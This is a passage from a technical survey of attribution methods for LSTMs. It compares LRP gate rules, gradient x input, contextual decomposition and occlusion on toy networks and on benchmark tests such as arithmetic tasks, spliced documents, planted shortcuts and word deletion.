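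$$R(g_t) = \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t \odot m.$$

If the forget gates stay at 0.9, the factor for a word 20 steps before the end is 0.12. If they stay at 0.99, it is 0.82 over 20 steps and 0.20 over the 160 words of an average Yelp review. Arras and colleagues conclude that only the last few steps get relevance unless the forget gates equal one.

The relevance of early words fades by the same factor as the network's memory of them, so this fading isn't in itself a flaw of LRP. It becomes a problem when an early word had its effect before it was forgotten, for example by setting a gate. In a standard LSTM, relevance can also fade more slowly than the formula suggests, because some of it travels back through the candidates and $h_{t-1}$, bypassing the forget gates.

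The product in front of $m$ is the term $e_t$ from the cell decomposition, which is word $t$'s contribution to the final memory. In this simplified LSTM, LRP and the cell decomposition differ only in how they handle the last tanh. The cell decomposition splits it in reading order, so the earlier of two equal contributions gets more. LRP splits it in proportion to the contributions, so equal contributions get equal shares, which is more sensible when word order made no difference. Without that tanh, as in the one-cell network, the two methods give identical scores.

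### Gradient × input with frozen gates

Signal-take-all without a stabiliser has a simple relation to gradient × input. Define a neuron's multiplier as its relevance divided by its value, $m_j = R_j / a_j$. At the output the relevance equals the score, so the multiplier is 1, which is also the derivative of the score with respect to itself. Going backward, the rules become

$$\text{weighted sum: } m_j = \sum_k w_{jk} m_k, \qquad \text{product: } m_s = a_g m_p, \qquad \text{activation } a = \varphi(z)\text{: } m_z = \frac{\varphi(z)}{z}\, m_a.$$

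The rule for weighted sums is the chain rule of calculus. The rule for products is also the chain rule, but with the gate treated as a constant. For activations, LRP replaces the chain rule's slope $\varphi'(z)$ with output divided by input. A word's relevance is its multiplier times its value, so it equals gradient × input calculated with these two changes.

For a ReLU, output divided by input equals the slope. This agrees with a known result, cited by Arras and colleagues, that gradient × input and LRP coincide in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max-pooling. They differ in an LSTM because the slope of tanh at 1.5 is 0.181, while output divided by input is 0.603. This accounts for the whole difference between the scores for "good", which are +0.025 with gradient × input and +0.084 with LRP. When the weight of "good" rises to 3, gradient × input falls to 0.003 but LRP rises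 to 0.092, as it should for a stronger word.

For "not", gradient × input gives −0.306 and LRP gives −0.381. Including the route through the second gate multiplies the gradient × input score by 1.455. Gradient × input also multiplies by the slope, 0.420, where LRP multiplies by 0.762.

We can therefore think of signal-take-all as explaining a simpler network whose gates are frozen at their values for this sentence. Deleting "not" would leave the contribution of "good" at 0.084 in the frozen network, but raises it to 0.453 in the real one.

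The multipliers also explain why this version of LRP is numerically stable. The ratio of output to input for tanh always lies between 0 and 1, so a small sum never produces huge shares in the candidates. A sigmoid, however, outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero. A gate with a weighted sum of 0.01 therefore has a ratio of about 50, and the identity rule can become unstable as soon as gates receive relevance. The proportional rule introduces more small denominators. In their sentiment experiments, Arras and colleagues needed $\epsilon = 0.2$ to keep it stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

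### Negated words in a trained sentiment model

Arras and colleagues (2017) tested signal-take-all on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts SST sentences into five classes with 46.3% accuracy. Across the 2,210 test sentences, the words with the highest relevance for "very positive" include "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and those with the lowest include "wrong", "n't" and "forgettable". The list isn't perfect, since "wall" is also among the highest. With squared gradients, which have no sign, the highest-scoring words include "broken-down" and "lackadaisical".

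In the example sentences, the relevance of "not" and "n't" depends on the words that follow. In "do n't waste your money", "n't" counts as evidence against the class "very negative", but a negation before "funny" or "good" counts as evidence for it. In the one-cell network, "not" gets −0.381 whatever follows. A full LSTM can vary the relevance of "not" in several ways. Later forget gates can erase what "not" wrote in some memory cells and keep it in others, and later candidates can depend on "not". In the right-to-left pass, the network reads "not" after "good".

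For a more systematic test, Arras and colleagues paired the 50 words that the same network rated most positive with negations that it classified as neutral on their own. They kept only the negations that made the network predict "negative" for at least 40% of their pairs, which left "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". The network classified 213 of the 250 resulting pairs as negative. The table shows the average relevance for the predicted class, with "not", "very", "good" and "bad" standing for groups of similar words.

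| Phrase | Predicted class | "not" | "very" | "good" or "bad" | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | Negative | +2.5 | | −1.4 | 213 |
| "not very good" | Negative | +2.74 | −0.34 | −2.00 | 1,745 |
| "very good" | Very positive | | +1.1 | +4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | Very negative | | +0.8 | +4.3 | 173 |

The negation supports the class "negative" and the positive word opposes it. The one-cell network has the same pattern, with the signs reversed because its score measures positive sentiment. A network that treated "never" as another negative word and added up the words' scores would also produce this pattern. The negations were classified as neutral on their own, which is evidence against this explanation. But a word is classified as neutral whenever the neutral class scores highest, so a negation could still have added to the score for "negative".

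The averages also cover only cases where negation worked. Before this selection, the sentiment model classified 60% of the negated positive pairs as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. Negating a negative word almost never worked, as in the one-cell network. The sentiment model classified 81% of those pairs as negative and 18% as very negative, so Arras and colleagues left them out.

Heatmaps like these can help explain individual mistakes. The network misclassifies "it never fails to engage us", and the relevances suggest that it ignored "never" and reacted to "fails". It handles "never engages us" correctly, and Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed the negation in the misclassified phrase. Signal-take-all would also give "never" little relevance if the word had acted only through a gate, so the wrong prediction is an important part of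 the evidence that the network ignored it.

LRP's phrase scores don't measure interactions because, like those of the cell decomposition, they are sums of word scores. A user could run LRP again on "good" alone and compare 0.453 with 0.084, but that would measure the interaction by changing the input rather than through LRP.

### An event that acts only through a gate

Arras and colleagues themselves provide the clearest case against ignoring gates. They used a game in which an agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag earn a reward, and the whole reward comes at the end of the episode. They trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the sequence of states and actions, then used LRP to find which steps the prediction depended on.

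The network had learned to store the fact that the agent had the moneybag, and to use it to open the input gate of a memory cell that counts coins. With signal-take-all, the coins get relevance but the moneybag gets none. With the proportional and half rules, the moneybag and the moves that led to it get relevance. In an episode where the agent collects coins without the moneybag, the coins correctly get no relevance.

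Suppose the agent finds the moneybag and then collects three coins worth 1 each. Signal-take-all assigns a relevance of 1 to each coin and 0 to the moneybag. This accurately describes what entered the counter, but it is useless for teaching the agent, because the reward would have been zero without the moneybag. The half rule sends a relevance of 1.5 to the gates, and from there it can reach the moneybag.

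This result differs from the one for "not good", where the half rule gave "not" credit with the wrong sign, because the gates behaved differently. The moneybag opened a gate that is normally almost closed, so nearly everything that passed through was due to the moneybag, and it is reasonable to credit it with a share. "Not" closed a gate that was half open, so its effect is the signal that did not pass through. None of the four rules can measure that effect. Signal-take-all leaves it out, while the other three give "not" misleading credit instead.

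The evidence from the game is limited to heatmaps for individual episodes, and the network wasn't a standard LSTM. On standard LSTMs, the same researchers found that signal-take-all was consistently better than the other three rules. As in the one-cell network, a small amount of relevance also got stuck in the game network, particularly in the input gate at the first step.

*GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects signal-take-all for gated attention, in which a tanh branch and a sigmoid branch together determine how much weight each part of a brain scan gets. Because both branches affect the weight, the idea that a gate only controls the flow of information is less convincing there. The study instead splits relevance between the branches according to their absolute values, measured after the activation functions so that both are bounded.

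### Cells redesigned for LRP

Another approach is to change the LSTM so that fewer cases are difficult for LRP. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed a set of changes, which *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* develops further.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Remove the forget gate | Relevance no longer fades with time |
| Replace the candidate's tanh with a sigmoid, scaled by 2, 3 or 4 | All contributions are positive and can't cancel |
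| Connect the candidate only to the current input | Its relevance goes straight to that input |
| Connect the gates only to the previous output | The current input gets relevance only through its candidate |
| Give the candidate and the input gate negative biases | The memory doesn't drift upward when nothing happens |

The memory update is then

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad i_t = \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad g_t = \lambda\,\sigma(W_g x_t + b_g),$$

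where $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. The memory can only grow. With both biases at zero and no other input, a cell would add $0.25\lambda$ at every step. With biases of −4 it adds only about $0.0003\lambda$.

The one-cell network for "not good" already has most of these features, but its candidates can be negative and its gate is half open at rest. These two properties caused the trouble with the half and proportional rules. In the redesigned cell, the negative bias keeps the input gate mostly closed until something opens it, so it makes sense to give the gate a share of the relevance.

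The deep Taylor argument also changes because a product of two sigmoids is never zero, so the point used to assign all the relevance to the signal no longer exists. Arras and colleagues therefore recommend considering other rules for these cells.

Two simpler versions of the cell remove more gates. The first, used in the moneybag game, also removes the output gate, because an output gate can hide a contribution for many steps until a later input opens the gate. The second has no gates, so its memory is a sum of candidates and LRP can divide it without a rule for products. Cells of this second kind can still distinguish some sequences, because different biases can make them respond to different time steps.

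These changes make the model easier to explain by restricting what it can do. A memory that never shrinks can't delete anything, so the network has to represent a correction in another cell and subtract it in the final layer. Arras and colleagues expect that the simplified network may need more memory cells to solve the same problems, and they leave studying its capabilities to future work.

### Dividing up a delayed reward

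The moneybag game is a small version of a general problem in reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long episode has to find out which actions earned the reward. RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward from the whole sequence of states and actions. It then divides the prediction into one contribution per step and gives the agent each contribution as an immediate reward. A final correction covers any difference between the prediction and the actual total. Since every episode keeps its total reward, the best way to behave stays the same even if the division is poor, and a good division only makes learning faster.

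LRP is one of three ways they consider for dividing the prediction, along with integrated gradients and differences between consecutive predictions. They prefer the differences. The LSTM predicts the final reward after every step, and a step's contribution is the change in this prediction:

$$r_t = S(x_1, \dots, x_t) - S(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This resembles the cell difference of Murdoch and Szlam and gives the same scores for "not good". In the moneybag game, it would behave quite differently from signal-take-all. A well-trained network should raise its prediction as soon as the agent picks up the moneybag, because coins are now worth something, so the moneybag gets credit without any rule for gates. This works only because the network has learned to predict the final reward at every step. If a sentiment model is trained only on its final output, its predictions halfway through a sentence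 need not be sensible.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues object to LRP and integrated gradients because both use information from later in the episode. The same action in the same situation can then get different rewards depending on what happens afterwards, which adds noise to learning. They also warn that using gates while giving them no relevance may lead to inconsistencies.

All the reported RUDDER experiments use differences of predictions, so their results aren't evidence for LRP. On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method in the comparison. On 52 Atari games, the advantage was smaller. Adding RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm raised final scores in 29 games and lowered them in 23, though it helped considerably in four games selected for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling.

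Several later methods divide an episode's total reward among its steps without explaining a trained predictor. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one trains a model to output step rewards that add up to the total, another spreads the total evenly over all steps, and a third combines the two ideas by fitting the total from a random selection of steps.

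## Tests in which the right attribution is known

When a network misclassifies a review and the attribution highlights an odd word, researchers can't tell from the review alone whether the attribution is wrong or the network relied on that word. If they know the correct answer in advance and the network gives it almost every time, they can largely rule out an error by the network, so a strange attribution counts against the method that produced it.

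Such a test needs a task in which little of the output has to be divided among the inputs by convention. Adding two numbers is an obvious choice, since each number contributes its own value to the sum. Knowing every weight of the network is not enough, as the one-cell network for "not good" shows. The methods still give "good" different attributions there, and the differences are defensible because the two words interact.

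### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues hid two numbers in a sequence of other numbers. Every step has two entries, one of which is zero. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the number is in the first row, and at all other steps it is in the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdots & n_a & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_b & \cdots & 0\\ n_1 & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_t & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_T\end{pmatrix}$$

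The network has to output $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. The numbers have absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and only the addition task includes negative numbers. Training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and test sequences 13 or 14. An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can solve either task. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached a mean squared error below 0.0001. Arras and colleagues used 50 networks that reached this error for each task, and their error also stayed below 0.0001 on the test sequences.

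The table shows the correlation between each number and its relevance, in percent. It should be 100 for both numbers in addition, and 100 and −100 in subtraction. "Share" is the percentage of all relevance, ignoring signs, that goes to the two numbers.

| Method | Addition: first | second | share | Subtraction: first | second | share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all LRP | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
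| Gradient × input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| CD | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half rule | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute rule | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

The three LRP rules that give relevance to gates fail even on addition. Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps would give the two numbers about 15% of it, and the proportional and absolute rules give them only slightly more.

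Occlusion and CD fail only at subtraction, where the network has to keep track of which number came first, unlike in addition. The sum of the two numbers' CD scores differs from the network's output by a mean squared error of 0.05, which is worse than the error of about 0.04 from scoring both numbers zero. CD's results also vary a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the first number's correlation. The published code had a known error that made each phrase one step too long, but Arras and colleagues had corrected it, so it doesn't explain these results.

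They suggest that occlusion fails because it removes a number from the input, and the network was trained only on inputs with two numbers. For CD, they suspect saturated gates, whose values are so close to 0 or 1 that the sigmoid is nearly flat. Saturation would make CD's way of splitting an activation function inaccurate.

### Does CD miscalculate or credit the wrong part?

"Inaccurate" is an odd description of CD, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the true state however saturated the gates are. A small network that subtracts shows what else can go wrong. Let $m_t$ be the entry in the first row and $u_t$ the entry in the second, and leave out tanh so that nothing in the candidate is curved:

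$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \qquad g_t = -m_t - 2c_{t-1}, \qquad i_t = \sigma(20 - 80u_t).$$

The gate is open by default and closes whenever the second row contains a number. The first number therefore puts $-n_a$ into the memory. The second number adds $-n_b + 2n_a$, which leaves $n_a - n_b$.

Suppose the sequence is 0.9, a number to ignore, and 0.6. The memory goes from −0.9 to −0.9 to 0.3, which is the correct answer. The methods give these scores:

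| Method | 0.9 | Ignored number | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all LRP | +0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Gradient × input | +0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Occlusion | +0.9 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| CD | −0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |

CD gives the first number the wrong sign. After the first step, $\beta$ is −0.9. At the ignored number, the gate's bias share is 1 and the context's share is −1, so they sum to 0 and the gate is closed. The candidate, 1.8, belongs to the phrase, so CD adds $1 \times 1.8$ to $\beta$ and $-1 \times 1.8$ to $\gamma$. This changes $\beta$ to +0.9 although the memory hasn't changed. At the last step, $\beta$ returns to −0.9. The sign of the final score depends on how many steps follow the number.

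CD's failure in this network is due entirely to which terms it credits. Saturation still matters because it maximizes the shares of the bias and the context, and in that sense Arras and colleagues were right to consider it.

CD's −0.9 is also what the network would output if every other step were blank, with zeros in both rows. Blank steps never occur in training, because each step has a number in one row or the other. Although CD never changes the input, it has the same problem as occlusion here, because its score describes the network in a situation it was never trained for.

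Blank steps also explain occlusion's errors better than the loss of a number that matters does. When occlusion blanks the ignored number, both numbers that matter are still there, but the gate opens and the sign of the memory reverses. The output becomes −1.5, and the ignored number gets a relevance of +1.8. In the trained networks, occlusion gave about three quarters of the relevance to steps that the network should ignore. On sequences as long as those in the test, occlusion on the small network would give the two numbers that matter about a quarter of the relevance, close to the reported 25.4%.

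Some evidence suggests that the trained networks subtract in a similar way. Signal-take-all multiplies by gates and by ratios that are never negative, so both numbers get relevance of the same sign on the direct route through the candidate. The signs can differ only if the first number also passes through a later candidate with a negative recurrent weight, as it does here. The match isn't perfect, because occlusion's correlation with the second number would be −100% in the small network, but the reported figure is −69%.

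The version of CD that Jumelet and colleagues used for phrases multiplies the phrase's content by the complete gates. It gives +0.9 and −0.6 on the small network. Arras and colleagues tested only the original CD rule, so their result is evidence against that rule, not against forward decomposition in general.

### More memory cells

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that signal-take-all's near-perfect results on the arithmetic tasks get worse as the LSTM gets more memory cells, though they give no figures. They suspect that the gates in larger networks help to store the numbers' values. They add that the same thing can happen with addition if all the numbers are positive.

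The moneybag game exposed this weakness when an event that acted only through a gate got no relevance. The one-cell tasks favour signal-take-all because the numbers have to pass through the candidate. These tasks may also be unusually difficult for CD, since a larger network could keep the two numbers in separate cells and would not have to reverse its memory.

Arras and colleagues treat the test as a minimum requirement, and consider a method generally less suitable if it fails on such a small LSTM. That judgment seems a little too strong for CD, which did about as well as signal-take-all when they deleted words from film reviews.

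### Finding the zeros in a sequence of digits

The subtraction task tests whether relevance has the right size and sign. An easier test is whether relevance is assigned to the right inputs. Yang, Tresp and colleagues ran this easier test in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks* before they applied LRP to treatment decisions for breast cancer, where they could only compare the relevances with clinical knowledge.

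They trained an LSTM to detect whether a sequence of 1 to 32 handwritten MNIST digits contained a zero. The LSTM was right 97.2% of the time. Like signal-take-all, their version of LRP gives gates no relevance. They summed the relevance of each image's pixels and checked whether the zeros ranked highest. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen zero outranks a randomly chosen other digit, averaged 0.987 over five runs. The area under the precision–recall curve, a stricter measure when zeros are rare, was 0.935.

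In one example, a 6 also gets high relevance. Yang and colleagues point out that it looks very much like a 0, so the LSTM probably misread it and LRP was right to give it high relevance. The test still counts this as an error by LRP. Sequences that contain several zeros raise a similar problem. One zero is enough to determine the answer, so a network could ignore the rest, and a faithful attribution would then score lower for giving them little relevance. The average score is 0.987, so such cases can have lowered it only slightly, but Yang and colleagues tested no other method, so it is unclear how hard the task is.

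### Spliced documents

For ordinary text, Poerner and colleagues created a known answer by mixing documents. They trained networks on Yelp reviews in two classes and on newsgroup posts about 20 topics. Then they shuffled the sentences of the test documents and joined them in groups of ten. If a network classifies a mixture as electronics, the word that the explanation method scores highest should come from an electronics post, which counts as a hit. They dropped mixtures that the network assigned to a class none of the sentences came from, which removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup mixtures and almost none of the Yelp ones.

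This keeps every sentence intact, unlike deleting words, and requires no human annotation, which can mislead. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network can reasonably use it to identify that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant in one post, but the human annotator did not.

### The subject of a verb

Their second test uses Wikipedia sentences cut off just before the verb, from which a network predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. If the prediction is right, the highest-scoring word should be the subject. If it is wrong, the network has presumably followed some other noun, so the highest-scoring word should be a noun with the predicted number. Scoring the wrong predictions separately is a good idea because a method that always pointed to the subject would look convincing but misdescribe the network whenever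 the network made a mistake.

The table gives the percentage of hits for the LSTMs. DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP, explains the difference between the network's score for the input and its score for a baseline input. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on 3,000 random fragments of one to six words.

| Method | Yelp mixtures | Newsgroup mixtures | Subject, right predictions | Matching noun, wrong predictions |
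|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all LRP | 91 | 79 | 86 | 52 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 85 | 52 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 | 57 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 | 55 |
| Occlusion of one word | 74 | 60 | 86 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 | 46 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 59 | 73 | 46 |
| Gradient length | 67 | 25 | 63 | 19 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 | 12 |

A random word already scores 70% on Yelp, so the scores in that column are less impressive than they look. For agreement, a better baseline is to always choose the last word before the verb, which is the subject 66% of the time. LIMSSE scores only one point above that baseline, and the gradient's length scores below it. LIMSSE's fragments are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject.

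Gradient × input matched LRP on the arithmetic tasks but was clearly worse here. On newsgroup posts, integrated gradients improved the result by only one point, although Poerner and colleagues had expected it to close the gap by correcting for saturation.

Occlusion's score depends heavily on how much text it removes. Hiding three words at a time raises the score on Yelp mixtures from 74% to 93%, but lowers it on subjects from 86% to 71%. A review usually has several words pointing to the same class, so the prediction holds when only one is hidden. An agreement sentence often has a single subject, and hiding the neighbouring words with it makes the subject's own effect harder to isolate.

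Poerner and colleagues also tested gated recurrent units and two quasi-recurrent networks, which compute their gates and candidates with a convolution over nearby words. LRP identified the subject 90% or 91% of the time on all three, while gradient × input ranged from 56% to 81%. They recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only where short phrases decide the class. They did not test CD.

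Their known answers are only approximate. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is as good a clue to a plural verb as "events". They argue that such exceptions affect the absolute percentages but not the comparison between methods. This is reasonable for large gaps, such as 79% against 59% on newsgroup mixtures, but less convincing for gaps of a few points, because methods may differ in how often they pick a word like "few". The score also depends on a single word, so a method can score perfectly even if the rest of its attribution is noise.

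### Planted shortcuts

A network's reliance on particular words is more certain if researchers put the words there. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to a fifth as many extra training examples as the original data contained, and let these words determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word gives away the label.
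- A word gives away the label only if another special word is also present.
- Two words always occur together, and their order determines the label.

For the last two, they also scattered single special words through the ordinary examples, so that one word alone predicts nothing.

They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. Their bidirectional LSTMs correctly classified at least 99.8% of test examples whose labels followed the planted rule. The same LSTMs trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The shortcut must therefore account for the difference, so a good attribution should rank the planted words first.

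The table shows the percentage of top-ranked words that were planted, counting the top word for the first shortcut and the top two for the others. Each range covers three datasets: SST, longer film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. LIME resembles LIMSSE, but masks random words instead of cutting out fragments.

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
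| Gradient × input | 100 | 35–76 | 81–92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99–100 | 67–95 | 80–95 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 100 | 66–85 | 66–85 |
| Gradient length | 37–100 | 50–54 | 51–56 |

Success with a single word is weak evidence of success with harder shortcuts. Gradient × input always finds the single word, but on the longer film reviews it finds only 35% of the words in the second kind of shortcut. The gradient's length finds about half of the planted words when there are two. On the toxicity data, a reader would have to go 26 words down its ranking, on average, to find both words of a context shortcut.

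The methods rank differently on other architectures. On BERT, the gradient's length found 87% to 100% of the planted words, while gradient × input found only 29% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP or CD. The context shortcut would be a particularly useful test of signal-take-all, because that rule could miss a context word that only opens a gate, as it missed the moneybag. CD might also miss the context word when scoring single words, but it might show it as an interaction between the two words.

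### LSTMs with weights set by hand

In all these tests, researchers knew the task but not how the network solved it. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) removed this uncertainty by using four networks whose weights Hao chose by hand. The networks solve their tasks perfectly, and Hao used them to test five methods: the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and signal-take-all LRP.

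The simplest network checks whether a string has more a's than b's. It adds a fixed amount to one memory cell for every "a" and subtracts the same amount for every "b". Gradient × input and integrated gradients give the expected scores, positive for "a" and negative for "b". LRP does so only until the two letters balance. In "aabbb", the memory is back at zero after four letters, and LRP passes no relevance back through a memory of zero, so the first four letters score zero and only the last "b" gets any relevance. Conservation holds, since the first four scores should add up to zero, but the individual scores are wrong.

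The problem almost disappears when the memory is slightly off zero. When Hao saturated the gates so much that the memory was almost exactly zero once the letters balanced, LRP gave no relevance to the balanced beginning in 99.8% of the test strings that had one. With slightly less saturated gates, which brought the memory to about −0.001, the share fell to 6.5%. A trained LSTM with many cells is unlikely to have all of them at zero at once, so this failure is probably rare in practice.

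Another task is to detect certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" anywhere after it. Hao built two networks for this task whose classifications match on every string. One counts letters and pairs in separate memory cells. In "acb", LRP assigns relevance to the "b" but none to the "a", which adds nothing to the counter for pairs. Occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients mostly assign relevance to both letters.

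The other network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. At every step, the network clears its memory and writes the new state. For the predicted class, LRP, the gradient and gradient × input score only the last letter, although earlier letters also determine the answer. Integrated gradients produces scores with no obvious pattern. Occlusion is better at finding the letters whose removal changes the answer, but its scores are also erratic because the network treats a blank as a restart.

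LRP does best on the most complicated network, which reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. The gates and candidates are so saturated that all three gradient methods give zero everywhere. Occlusion only sometimes finds the matching opening bracket. LRP highlights it whenever there is one, and gives the other unclosed brackets smaller scores the further they are from the top of the stack. This matches the network's arithmetic, which weights the brackets by powers of two.

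Hao concludes that people should view attribution heatmaps with scepticism, because none of the five methods works on all four networks and it is usually unknown which kind of computation a trained LSTM has learned. Hao did not test CD on these networks but suggests doing so in future work. The pair-detecting networks would be a good test of CD because they contain a real interaction whose mechanism is known.

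## Tests by word deletion and by comparison with simpler models

The correct attribution is known for a subtraction task or a network with weights set by hand, but not for a film review. Researchers can still delete the words that an attribution ranks highest in a review and check whether the prediction changes. They can also compare the scores with a simpler model, with words that people marked, or with scores from an untrained network.

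### Removing words in order of relevance

Arras and colleagues used a deletion test in 2017 to compare signal-take-all LRP with squared gradients on their five-class SST model:

1. Keep the test sentences with at least ten words, which leaves 1,849 of 2,210.
2. Score every word once, on the full sentence, for the sentence's true class.
3. If the network classified the sentence correctly, remove the highest-scoring word, then the next highest, and so on. Accuracy on these sentences starts at 100% and should fall quickly.
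4. If the network was wrong, remove the lowest-scoring words first, because they should be the ones that count against the true class. Accuracy starts at 0% and should rise.
5. Repeat with randomly chosen words for comparison.

The test removed up to five words per sentence by setting their embeddings to zero. Removing words chosen by LRP changed the accuracy more than removing words chosen by squared gradients, on both correctly classified and misclassified sentences. On the misclassified sentences, squared gradients did worse than random removal. A squared gradient is never negative, so its lowest values go to words that hardly affect the prediction, such as "into" and "that", while random removal sometimes deletes a word that pushed the network toward the wrong class. The version of LRP that distributes the biases' relevance among the inputs did slightly worse than the default.

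In 2019, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with more methods, removing up to three words. They scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion based on the class's probability scores 100.

| Method | Most relevant words removed | Least relevant words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in score | 96 | 50 |
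| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute rule | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half rule | −3 | 3 |

The reported standard deviations reach 16 points in the first column and 5 in the second, so the first column doesn't separate the top four methods from each other, though it does separate them from the three LRP rules that give relevance to gates. Those rules also failed on the arithmetic tasks, and failing two such different tests is a good reason not to use them on standard LSTMs.

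The second column puts every method that explains a single class's score at a disadvantage. Suppose that removing one word raises the true class's score by 1 and a rival's by 1.5, while removing another raises the true class's score by 0.5 and lowers the rival's by 1. Only the second removal helps the true class to win, but score-based occlusion ranks the first higher. Probability-based occlusion takes all five classes into account. LRP does as well as score-based occlusion, so its result of 49 mostly reflects the choice to explain a single class's score. Starting the backward pass from the difference between two class scores, as Hao did for verbs, might raise that figure.

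Step 4 also requires the true class, which a user with a new review doesn't know. Arras and colleagues themselves found LRP heatmaps more helpful when computed for the predicted class.

### How close occlusion is to the test

Probability-based occlusion records how far the class's probability falls without each word, and the deletion test then removes the word with the largest fall. When only one word is removed, no other ranking can lower the probability further, as long as both procedures remove words in the same way. Arras and colleagues therefore used this method to define the top of the scale, so its score of 100 isn't evidence that it explains the network better. LRP's 97 is more informative because LRP scores words using only the full sentence.

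An attribution can also be fitted to the test itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method for images that optimizes a ranking directly for how the output changes as pixels are removed or restored. A high score on the same measure then mostly confirms that the optimization worked. Other tests favour other methods. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers measure faithfulness by whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that integrated gradients passes trivially. LRP would have a similar advantage because of conservation.

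The deletion test also uses only the order of the scores. On "not good", gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, the Shapley value, CD and LRP all make "not" the strongest evidence for a negative prediction, so the test would remove "not" first for all six, although their scores for "good" range from 0.025 to 0.453. A good result in the table is evidence that a method finds influential words, but little evidence about whether the sizes of its scores are right or which words it assigns interactions to.

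### Redundant words and broken sentences

"Not bad" in the one-cell network shows how the test can penalize a reasonable attribution. The score is −0.464, and LRP attributes −0.381 of it to "not" and −0.084 to "bad". But removing "not" changes the score by only 0.012, because "bad" then passes through a wider gate and makes up for the loss. CD and occlusion both rank "bad" first, and removing "bad" changes the score by 0.084. The test would favour their ranking, although "not" put most of the negative content into the memory, because deletion measures how the score changes without a word rather than what the word contributed in the forward pass.

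The prediction stays negative if either one of the two words is deleted. Longer reviews often contain several words that support the same class, so deleting a word that contributed to the prediction may not change it.

Deletion also creates unnatural inputs, as occlusion does. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues remove the words and join up the rest, and acknowledge that the result may be partly ungrammatical. Setting the embeddings to zero gave similar results, which is reassuring, but it also produces unnatural inputs.

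Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. They often ended up with one or two words that looked like nonsense to people, while the network remained as confident as before. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the deleted words didn't matter, because the network may be overconfident about inputs that belong to no class.

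Most recent work on this problem concerns images, and its results are discouraging. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods depended on the value that replaced the deleted pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests often do poorly at separating valid attributions from random ones. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that scores higher than leading methods on common measures.

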